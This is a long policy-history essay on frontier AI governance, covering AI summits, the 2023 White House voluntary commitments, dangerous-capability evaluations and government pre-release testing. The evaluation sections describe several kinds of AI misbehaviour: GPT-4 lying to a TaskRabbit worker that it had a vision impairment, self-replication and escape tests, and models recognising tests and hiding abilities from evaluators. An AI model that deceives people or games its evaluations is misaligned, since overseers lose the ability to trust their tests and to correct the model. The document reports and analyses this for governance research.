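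The Americans gave no official reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that they disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. In a speech covered by Shivaram (2025) for NPR, Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". If the reports are right, the Americans objected to topics France had added to the agenda, while the British wanted topics it had removed.

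Other countries dropped out with less publicity. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye joined at Bletchley but are not on the Paris list. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says several countries from the Bletchley process refused to sign.

The passage in the New Delhi text closest to the Bletchley declaration appears under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". At Bletchley, governments had written that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them was "especially urgent". The New Delhi text reads "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The shared opening suggests that someone adapted the Bletchley sentence, replacing "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important".

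This softening began before the summit. A draft of 10 February, circulated to member states in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already had the same passage and no mention of safety. According to its cover note, the draft was a revised version, so negotiators may have removed stronger language earlier. Singh and colleagues report that the responsible working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI" and proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of testing tools. The declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons", apparently the same project under a new name.

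The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi text, and Singh and colleagues later counted 92 countries, including Iran. They credit India with balancing very different approaches to AI. That is a fair description of the diplomacy, but the text describes no risks and makes its projects voluntary, so endorsing it commits a country to little.

The word "frontier" did appear elsewhere in New Delhi, when thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test models better in underrepresented languages. These promises are useful but unrelated to the severe risks for which the white paper had defined the term. The official outcome left out risks such as loss of control, although Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit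 that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that delegates had discussed them "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever".

### Whether the companies set the agenda

Making Science Public records that Jack Stilgoe, who complained that industry had set the summit's agenda, also thought most of the risks on it were imaginary. He and others held a fringe event on subjects they thought the summit was neglecting, including policing, workers' rights, surveillance and AI's effect on the climate. Noel Sharkey, an AI researcher at Sheffield, argued that looking for risks that might never exist distracted from the inaccurate and prejudiced systems police and employers were already using.

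Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who pointed to the white paper in reply, added that most of its authors did not work at OpenAI. He was right. Of the 24 authors, eight list an AI company or a company's research arm among their affiliations, and four of those list OpenAI. A ninth did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. But counting authors understates OpenAI's part in the paper. The paper places three people in its highest category of contribution, for those who did the most to write and direct it, and two of them were at OpenAI. The company also published the paper on its own website.

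The paper's content is harder to reconcile with the idea of an industry agenda, because it argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and that governments should have enforcement powers, possibly including licensing. This doesn't prove that the company authors were disinterested, since large companies may welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Still, a company that wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to publish such a paper.

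Stilgoe's case is stronger against the Bletchley Declaration. Its signatories called bias, privacy and fairness "critically important", but set out a joint agenda that deals only with frontier AI. Their definition of it also derives from the British one, which is closer in wording to the companies' than to the white paper's.

The Paris summit was a rough test of what would happen without the term "frontier". The official programme covered jobs, energy use and public-interest AI, all close to the critics' concerns, while frontier risks moved to the side events. According to CSIS, the companies used the main stage to present new products, and none presented the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Industry was at least as prominent in Paris as it had been at Bletchley, so its influence can't have depended much on the term.

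### The term in American law

California gave the term legal force in SB 53, which defines a "frontier model" by the amount of computation used to train it. A model can therefore fall under the law without anyone having judged it dangerous. The statute defines catastrophic risk separately and requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they assess and limit it. The Bletchley declaration also treated advanced models and their dangers separately, but California can fine large developers that break its rules.

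Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 made danger part of the definition again. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" by assessing its ability to carry out cyberattacks. This is the only one of the four dangers listed in the white paper that counts. The benchmarks are classified, so outsiders can't easily check whether the NSA applies them consistently. Just Security calls "frontier models" jargon with a "sketchy origin story", but it worries more that the government and a few favoured companies could use the designation to control who gets access to new models.

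Outside government, the danger clause has survived in a fuller form. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is a report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. It defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with no computing threshold, and adds that it "may give rise to major risks" that are hard to anticipate. The definition also covers specialised models, as the Bletchley Declaration does, and the agents and robots built on frontier models. The report isn't an adopted text, but it shows that Chinese experts, whose colleagues used "frontier AI" neutrally in 2018 and 2019, now use it in something close to its 2023 sense.

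The word "frontier" has disappeared from the declarations that governments sign at summits but survives in American law. It still singles out the most advanced models for special attention there, though the federal order does so only for cyber risk. Because summit declarations never had legal force, the term is more binding now than it was in 2023. California's law has the most force, but its definition does not mention danger. The federal definition is closer in spirit to the white paper's, but it applies only to companies that choose to cooperate.

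## The White House voluntary commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, two weeks after the white paper on frontier AI appeared, the White House announced that seven companies had made eight voluntary commitments on AI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed, among other things, to test their most powerful models before release and to protect them from theft. The companies were probably doing much of this already, but the announcement put these practices into a government text, and other governments soon reused the wording.

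### From a meeting in May to eight promises

In early May the White House invited the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to meet Vice President Kamala Harris. According to Reuters' *Google, Microsoft CEOs called to AI meeting at White House* (2023), the White House told them in the invitation that companies "must make sure their products are safe before making them available to the public". The July document, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), repeats this duty in nearly identical words, so the administration had already formulated the basic principle before it met the companies.

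At the meeting on 4 May, officials and executives discussed openness about AI systems, ways to check that the systems are safe, and protection from attackers, according to the White House readout (2023). The July document groups its promises under similar headings: safety, security and trust. The companies also shaped the agenda by asking for a further meeting on cybersecurity, which the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) mentions. Without drafts or correspondence, it is hard to tell which side proposed a particular promise, but most resemble something older.

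| Heading | Promise | Earlier practice or writing | Mainly from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Red-team models, with outside experts | ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Companies and safety research |
| Safety | Share information about dangers and evaded safeguards | Threat-sharing in cybersecurity; a 2020 proposal to share AI incidents | Cybersecurity and AI policy research |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Protection of trade secrets; government security briefings | Companies and security officials |
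| Security | Reward outsiders who report flaws | "Bug bounties" for software | Cybersecurity |
| Trust | Mark AI-made audio and images | An industry standard for recording where media come from | Media and software companies |
| Trust | Publish models' abilities, limits and proper uses | "Model cards", which Google researchers proposed in 2018 | AI ethics research |
| Trust | Research bias, discrimination and privacy | Studies of unfair algorithms | AI ethics research and civil rights groups |
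| Trust | Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | Companies' existing projects | Companies |

The clearest trace of safety research is in the red-teaming promise. The companies agreed to pay attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, and bias. They also agreed to consider whether models could "self-replicate", meaning make copies of themselves. Self-replication was a typical concern of safety researchers, and ARC Evals had already tested GPT-4 for it with OpenAI's help. Testing for it had therefore become company practice before the idea reached the White House, and officials could have learned of it from researchers or the companies.

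Several other items had appeared together in 2020, when Miles Brundage of OpenAI and dozens of co-authors proposed red-teaming, rewards for reporting bias and safety problems, and sharing AI incidents. Interest in protecting model weights was broader. Companies had a financial reason to protect models that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, as Tim Fist points out in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). According to Ee and O'Brien's GovAI analysis, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, American security officials feared that China would steal the models, and the government had already briefed leading developers on cybersecurity.

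### Which models the promises covered

Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document named GPT-4, Claude 2 and three others as examples of that frontier. Fist connected this limit to the white paper, two of whose authors worked at CNAS, and pointed out that a company could release a model as capable as GPT-4 without having to test it under the commitments.

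Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Few of them were likely to overtake GPT-4, so the July limit would have left them with little to do. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version, covers any model more powerful than the company's own previous best, even if it is weaker than GPT-4. The September version was looser in other respects, however. Signatories had to consider each danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and could take account of their contracts when sharing information. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

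Both versions left out what a company should do if a test went badly. Ee and O'Brien noted that the decision to release a model didn't have to depend on red-teaming results, so a company could find a dangerous ability and release the model anyway without breaking its promise. The companies also made no agreement on when to publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Paul Scharre of CNAS called this "a gaping hole", because users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. Someone posted an uncensored variant of Meta's Llama 2 within a day of its release that month.

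### What the executive order and the G7 took over

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and the G7 group of wealthy democracies published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* describes the code as building on the White House promises, and the wording supports this. The July text mentions hacking abilities, "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications". The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has the same item almost word for word, with "enable" in place of "aid". The match is too close to be a plausible coincidence, as that item alone scores 73 on the scale used earlier for shared passages, compared with 40 for the sentence common to news reports and GovAI.

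| Promise | Executive Order 14110 | G7 code |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Developers of the largest models had to report results to the government | Adds nuclear weapons, disinformation and models that train other models |
| Sharing information | No duty to share with other companies | Adds reports of incidents |
| Protecting weights | The same developers had to report their protective measures | Adds algorithms, servers and datasets |
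| Rewards for reporting flaws | No duty | Suggested as one option |
| Marking AI content | Work on standards and guidance for federal agencies | Kept "where technically feasible" |
| Public reporting | Reports to the government instead | Adds risks to human rights |
| Bias and privacy research | Tasks for federal agencies | Adds democratic values and intellectual property |
| Major social problems | Tasks for federal agencies | Adds the UN's development goals |

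The executive order strengthened two promises that mattered most to the safety community, testing and the protection of model weights, by requiring companies to report what they had done. It did not require them to run the tests or meet a security standard. The public also lost some access to information, because the government did not have to share the companies' reports.

The G7 code kept far more of the White House list but had no more legal force. It covers "the most advanced AI systems" at every stage of their life, so models already in use in July 2023 are no longer exempt. It also includes adopting and disclosing risk management policies, which the White House list did not. The companies had committed to offering rewards for reporting flaws, but the G7 only encouraged organisations to consider them. The G7 governments undertook to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations followed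 the code, which the Biden administration had not done for its list.

### How well the companies kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight promises. The three indicators for the promise to protect model weights were whether the company had cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access. A company earned a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

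The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, had the lowest, 13%. Public reporting counts heavily in these totals because it has seven indicators, while rewards for reporting flaws have two. Weighting each promise equally lowers the average to 49%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, the scores are poor evidence that signing changed companies' behavior.

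Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, whether Palantir gets zero, as in the paper's main text (a 17% average), or full marks, as in its tables (23%). Rewards for reporting flaws averaged 34% and red-teaming 35%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every listed kind of risk, and only they showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Watermarking and similar methods scored 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or images received the points anyway. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

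These scores measure what the companies disclosed, not what they did. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but not evidence that they had kept every other promise. A detailed account of how a company protects its weights might even help thieves, so a company may have scored zero because it kept its protections secret, not because it was careless. But that secrecy also leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the company is careful.

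Other evidence suggests that some companies met the wording of a promise but did little to achieve its purpose. In July 2024 the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told the newsletter Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models. He also found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested for self-replication. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be an early step towards self-replication. At the end of 2024 Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for its reward programme, so either the programme had improved or their criteria were more lenient than Stein-Perlman's.

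### A bridge to law or a substitute for it

The Biden administration's July document calls the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) that "we do need legislation". He also said the government would use every lever it had to enforce the promises, though it had no obvious way to do so. In September the White House called the list a "bridge to government action".

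Others feared that the promises would make legislation less likely. The promises were much weaker than several bills then before Congress, and Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) warned that opponents of those bills could use the promises as a reason for delay. Axios also found that the promises included no measure of success and no date for a progress report. Victor Menaldo, a political economist, told NPR that established companies like such arrangements because they, unlike newcomers, help write the rules. David Evan Harris (2024), a former Meta employee, gave senators a different reason for doubt. He testified that when Facebook cut back on viral videos in 2018, TikTok took over the business, and Facebook later returned to the same kind of video. On this argument, a voluntary promise is least stable when a company loses customers by keeping it.

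The evidence better supports the view that the administration meant the list as a bridge to binding rules, and that it partly succeeded. Some rules on testing and the protection of weights followed within about three months, as reporting duties in the executive order. Congress never made the rest into law, and Trump revoked the order after less than 15 months, leaving the promises without the rules they were supposed to lead to. If the list was instead a substitute for such rules, there should be signs that legislators held back because of it. Congress's inaction is weak evidence for that, since few bills of any kind pass. Amazon's Shannon Kellogg called the promises "a foundation" for work with policymakers, which a company could say sincerely under either reading.

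### After January 2025

Trump's revocation did not cancel the promises, because the companies had made them. Shortly after the 2024 election, a reporter had asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, Inflection AI and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and several others replied in general terms about responsible AI.

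By March 2025 Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from the web page where it tracked its voluntary commitments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the change. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the removal unintentional and said, "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments". Anthropic has continued the testing and public reporting that it first promised to a government in those commitments, but the July 2026 version of the page links these practices to the G7 code and the Seoul commitments instead.

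On 29 September 2026, Trump returned to the method Biden had used in 2023, publishing an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. All the companies except xAI had signed Biden's list. The accord's four points centre on independent audits and internal controls, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball), which concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation. Unlike the 2023 commitments, the new ones have deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

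## Dangerous capability evaluations: what governments decided to test for

The companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 promised to test their models for particular dangers, but there was no standard way to do this. AI safety researchers had begun developing one a few months earlier. They called it dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do a specific harmful thing, such as help build a weapon or break into a computer network.

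### How testers run an evaluation

Testers pick a danger and break it down into tasks that a model would have to complete for the harm to happen. They give the model the tools it would need, such as a web browser or a command line, and score its attempts. Then they compare the score with a baseline, usually how well people do on the same tasks, because they can't tell from the score alone how much the model adds to what a criminal could already do.

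*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes METR's best-known test, which measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. This ability isn't harmful in itself, but a model would need it to run a cyberattack unsupervised. METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then worked out how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

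GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, according to METR estimates listed by the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The 2025 paper had estimated a doubling time of about seven months, but between these last two models the horizon doubled every three months. Later models have even longer horizons.

The paper found that models' 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as their 50% horizons, which would give Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of roughly two and a half hours. METR fits a symmetrical curve, so the same model should succeed about 20% of the time on 60-hour tasks, which are five times as long as its 50% horizon. An employer might find that success rate useless, but an attacker who could make five independent attempts would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

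### The first tests of GPT-4

ARC Evals tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the testers connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether this setup, running on a rented server with a small amount of money, could make more money, copy itself and become more robust. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding the model's traces. ARC Evals found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating on its own.

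In one famous episode, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4, which the testers had told to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that, according to ARC Evals' full report, people did a lot to set up and support the attempt. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie, but not that it could have got past the CAPTCHA alone.

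The reassuring overall result was also limited evidence, because ARC Evals couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further on the task). It also didn't have the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require tests that included both fine-tuning and the released version.

Later that year, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) named this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They tested four agents that combined GPT-4 or Claude with software tools, and the agents completed only the easiest of 12 tasks.

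### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) proposed making tests for dangerous capabilities part of company decisions and government regulation. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and researchers from GovAI and ARC. They distinguished a model's capabilities from its propensity to use them harmfully, and wanted developers to test for both. A model might be able to write a convincing phishing email, for example, but reliably refuse to do so.

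Propensity is much harder to test. A model may say that it doesn't mind being shut down and still resist when it has a real opportunity, so testers would need to check its behaviour in a very wide range of situations. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggested a cautious rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses them or the model itself uses them harmfully. Biden's order follows the same logic, since its definition disregards a developer's safeguards. Governments have adopted the proposal's capability tests more readily than its propensity tests.

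### From nine capabilities to one

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyberattack, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building other AI systems, situational awareness and self-proliferation. A model with situational awareness can, for example, tell whether it is being tested or in real use. A model that can self-proliferate can escape from the computer it runs on, earn money and run AI systems elsewhere. ARC Evals had already tested for roughly this ability.

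Executive Order 14110's definition of a dual-use foundation model gave three dangers as examples: weapons, cyberattack and evading human control. The definition also covered models that someone could easily modify to become dangerous. This addressed a weakness in the GPT-4 tests, which had not included fine-tuning. In comments published by CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre called all three risks "somewhat speculative", though he saw early signs of these abilities in the best models.

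The order's reporting duty covered different subjects. Until NIST, the federal standards agency, wrote guidance on testing, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence "real or virtual events", and self-replication. These four subjects closely match the July commitments, which also included bias. Testing for self-replication went from an experiment by a small non-profit to a presidential order in less than a year, probably by way of those commitments.

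| Text | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of human control | Other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Acquiring or building weapons | Finding and exploiting flaws, evading detection | Self-proliferation, deception, situational awareness | Persuasion, political strategy, long-term planning, building AI systems |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Automated discovery and use of flaws | Evading control by deception; self-replication in the reporting duty | Influencing events through tools, in the reporting duty |
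| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Biotechnology" | "Cybersecurity" | "Unintended issues of control" | Disinformation |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The same four, and explosives | Yes | A subject for research, not a named risk to test for | Chinese censorship and propaganda in models; foreign influence through AI |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | Expert-level help with the same four | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight | Evading the control of developer or user | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model |
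| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | No | The only criterion | No | None |

The researchers mostly listed abilities, while the later texts mostly list harms. Lawmakers have good reason to list harms, since abilities such as planning and political judgement are useful in ordinary work. But situational awareness, though harmless by itself, can make every other test unreliable, and none of the government texts in the table lists it.

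Texts that name the same danger may cover different cases. SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal directs closely would fall outside that clause. Executive Order 14409 addresses the hacking ability itself, whoever directs the model. SB 53 also excludes risks from information that people could get elsewhere in much the same form, so applying it means comparing what people can learn with and without the model.

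California's SB 53 sets a threshold for catastrophe hundreds of times lower than the one Shevlane and colleagues used. They wrote of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the law applies to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

### Why some dangers lasted longer than others

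California's law covers loss of human control but Trump's 2026 order does not, while federal policy still covers weapons and cyberattacks. This is probably because national security agencies already handled weapons and hacking, whereas no agency was responsible for keeping AI under human control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes an apparent shift of focus from AI safety to AI security.

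This explanation only partly fits the order, because the order also leaves out weapons. Weapons risks still appear in other federal documents. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate national security risks "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to the House Science Committee (2026). The AI Action Plan then assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for such risks. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the plan's statement that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future".

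Control also remains in federal policy. In the Action Plan (text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), the administration admitted that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Three days after signing the 2026 order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security. It requires that AI systems adopted by agencies be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

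Both documents treat control mainly as a quality the government needs in the systems it uses, since generals won't rely on a model they can't predict. Neither tells officials to test every frontier model for the ability to escape its developer. Lutnick's "such as" allows CAISI to run that test, but Biden's order was stronger because it named the danger.

Ease of testing may also explain what governments chose. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that cyber capability is a good basis for a legal threshold because the result is fairly objective, since a model either exploits a real flaw or doesn't. Experts disagree much more about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. This would explain why the 2026 order omits weapons, though Anthropic's Mythos had also just made hacking the most urgent worry. Ease of testing doesn't explain why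 CAISI's instructions name biosecurity and not loss of control, since both are hard to measure and testers have been working on self-replication since 2023. National security explains that difference better.

California's list probably lasted because companies were already using something like it. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) found that the safety frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all covered weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. SB 53 required large developers to publish such frameworks, so including loss of control added little new work for these three companies.

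Raman and colleagues also objected to the list, arguing that its focus on advanced and sometimes futuristic abilities distracts from the harms of current systems, such as large-scale discrimination, and from slow damage to democratic norms. Shevlane and colleagues had left out risks that depend heavily on wider social forces because they thought testing a model reveals little about them. That reasoning justifies excluding such harms from capability tests but not from the law.

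### How far to trust the results

Self-replication is among the oldest subjects of these tests, and the results still conflict. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that GPT-4o scored 0% on replication tasks over 100 trials, though it completed some of the steps. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported success with other systems, and noted that o1 had failed both of OpenAI's main tasks related to self-replication. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that 11 of 32 systems in this line of work succeeded.

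Much of the disagreement is about what counts as self-replication. OpenAI tested for steps a model would need to replicate, such as loading a language model onto a cloud service. Other researchers required a running copy. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks from the British AI Security Institute, also tests whether models can pass identity checks, acquire computing power and evade detection. TakeOverBench's *RepliBench* page gives a best score of 68%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The page shows no update for 13 months, so the score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

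A model that fails all 100 trials of a task may still be able to do it. If the trials are independent, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of failing all 100. With 95% confidence, zero successes in 100 trials rules out only success rates above about 3%. This result applies only to the instructions and tools the testers used.

Better instructions can bring out abilities that testers missed. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of GPT-3. Many months after its release, researchers found that it could solve problems much better if it reasoned step by step. Success on a test therefore shows that a model has an ability, while failure may only mean that nobody has found the right approach yet.

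Tests can also overestimate a model's capabilities. METR's 2025 paper found that AI agents did much worse on messier, less structured tasks, so a high score on tidy ones may exaggerate what a model could do in a real attack. Raman and colleagues recommend setting danger thresholds with a margin of safety, which allows for underestimates but sometimes means restricting a harmless model.

A more troubling objection is that models may recognise a test and behave differently. A model that hides an ability during a test would get the same score as one that lacks it. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 concluded that models now recognise tests and behave differently, and that reliable testing before release has become harder (cited in Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*). Shevlane and colleagues had warned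 of the possibility three years earlier.

Testers can sometimes tell from a model's written reasoning that it has recognised a test. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) examined models that used clues they could exploit only by reasoning in writing, and found that the reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that they had used the clues. A model that had to work out in writing that it was being tested might be detected in the same way, but one that recognised the test immediately would leave no written evidence.

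Outsiders can seldom check any of this themselves. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential claims about AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce, because companies withhold the prompts, scoring rules and model versions. They found that key parts of the risk report for Mythos remained redacted, even though Anthropic published a technical report and outside bodies ran their own evaluations.

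There are legitimate reasons to keep test details secret. Published questions can end up in training data, and a developer could train a model to pass the test. The details of a biological weapons test might also help someone build the weapon. As a compromise, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that approved reviewers see sensitive material in confidence. If that isn't possible, researchers should not use the result to claim that a model is safe enough to release.

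The 2026 federal order uses classified benchmarks, which Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts with the European Union's public criteria. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the NSA, which has the final say, is an intelligence agency and not a civilian body such as NIST. The White House allowed the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Unless they share them widely, this will be one of the hardest tests for outsiders to check, although it is the easiest to score objectively.

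### Word, function and force

Current federal policy no longer uses the term "dual-use foundation model". NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, reused Biden's definition in a report on models with openly available weights, but Trump's 2026 order uses "covered frontier model" instead. The term "evaluation" has survived, and the Action Plan has a section on building an "AI evaluations ecosystem", although it uses the word for tests of reliability and performance as well as danger.

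Responsibility for testing dangerous abilities has survived, but it is now divided. The National Security Agency covers hacking, and CAISI covers hacking along with biological and chemical weapons. Only state law clearly includes loss of control, and California lets companies choose their own tests for it. The state's SB 53 also partly addresses what models tend to do. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Without the exception for tests, a company that looked hard for deception would have to report what its own tests provoked.

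Biden's order could require developers to report test results, but not to run tests. Trump's order requires the NSA to build benchmarks whether or not companies like it, but gives the agency no power to demand an unreleased model, so Breaking Defense's (2026) report that there is "no opting-out of the NSA oversight" is true only in a limited sense. California's law has more legal force than either order. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law forbids materially false statements about these risks but sets no standard test or pass mark, so a company could comply with weak tests as long as it described them honestly.

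## Testing models before release: from company practice to government access

One remedy for weak company tests is to have outsiders test models before release. AI safety experts widely supported this in 2023. By the end of 2024, the British and American governments were running such tests with the companies' permission, and in 2026 President Trump gave the lead role to an intelligence agency.

### What experts wanted in 2023

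*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts on 50 things that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence might do to reduce risk. The paper defines this as AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of mental tasks. The seven researchers, all at GovAI, invited 92 people, mainly from AI companies, universities and civil society. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of them (55%) replied, rating each proposal from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

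| What companies should do | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Have outsiders audit their models | 1.8 |
| Red-team their models | 1.8 |
| Notify a state body before deployment | 0.9 |
| Notify other AI companies | 0.4 |

For each of the first four proposals, 98% of respondents agreed at least somewhat, so outside audits were about as popular as the company's own tests. Notifying a government before deployment was among the five least popular ideas, though the average response was still positive.

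Schuett and colleagues chose people for their expertise and availability, so the sample wasn't random. The missing replies matter less, because just over half of those invited would have supported outside audits even if everyone who didn't answer had opposed them. Company staff supported the 50 proposals most strongly, with an average score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. One likely reason is that many proposals came from what companies already did or planned to do, and the plans included outside audits.

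Schuett and colleagues also described how such practices become law. Companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies write them down, and legislators adopt the standards, though the steps often overlap. In this case, governments asked for access to the models before anyone had written a standard for testing them.

### The Bletchley promise

At London Tech Week in June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to new models. Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* noted that all the major companies wanted some regulation, but nobody had settled how much or who should bear the burden.

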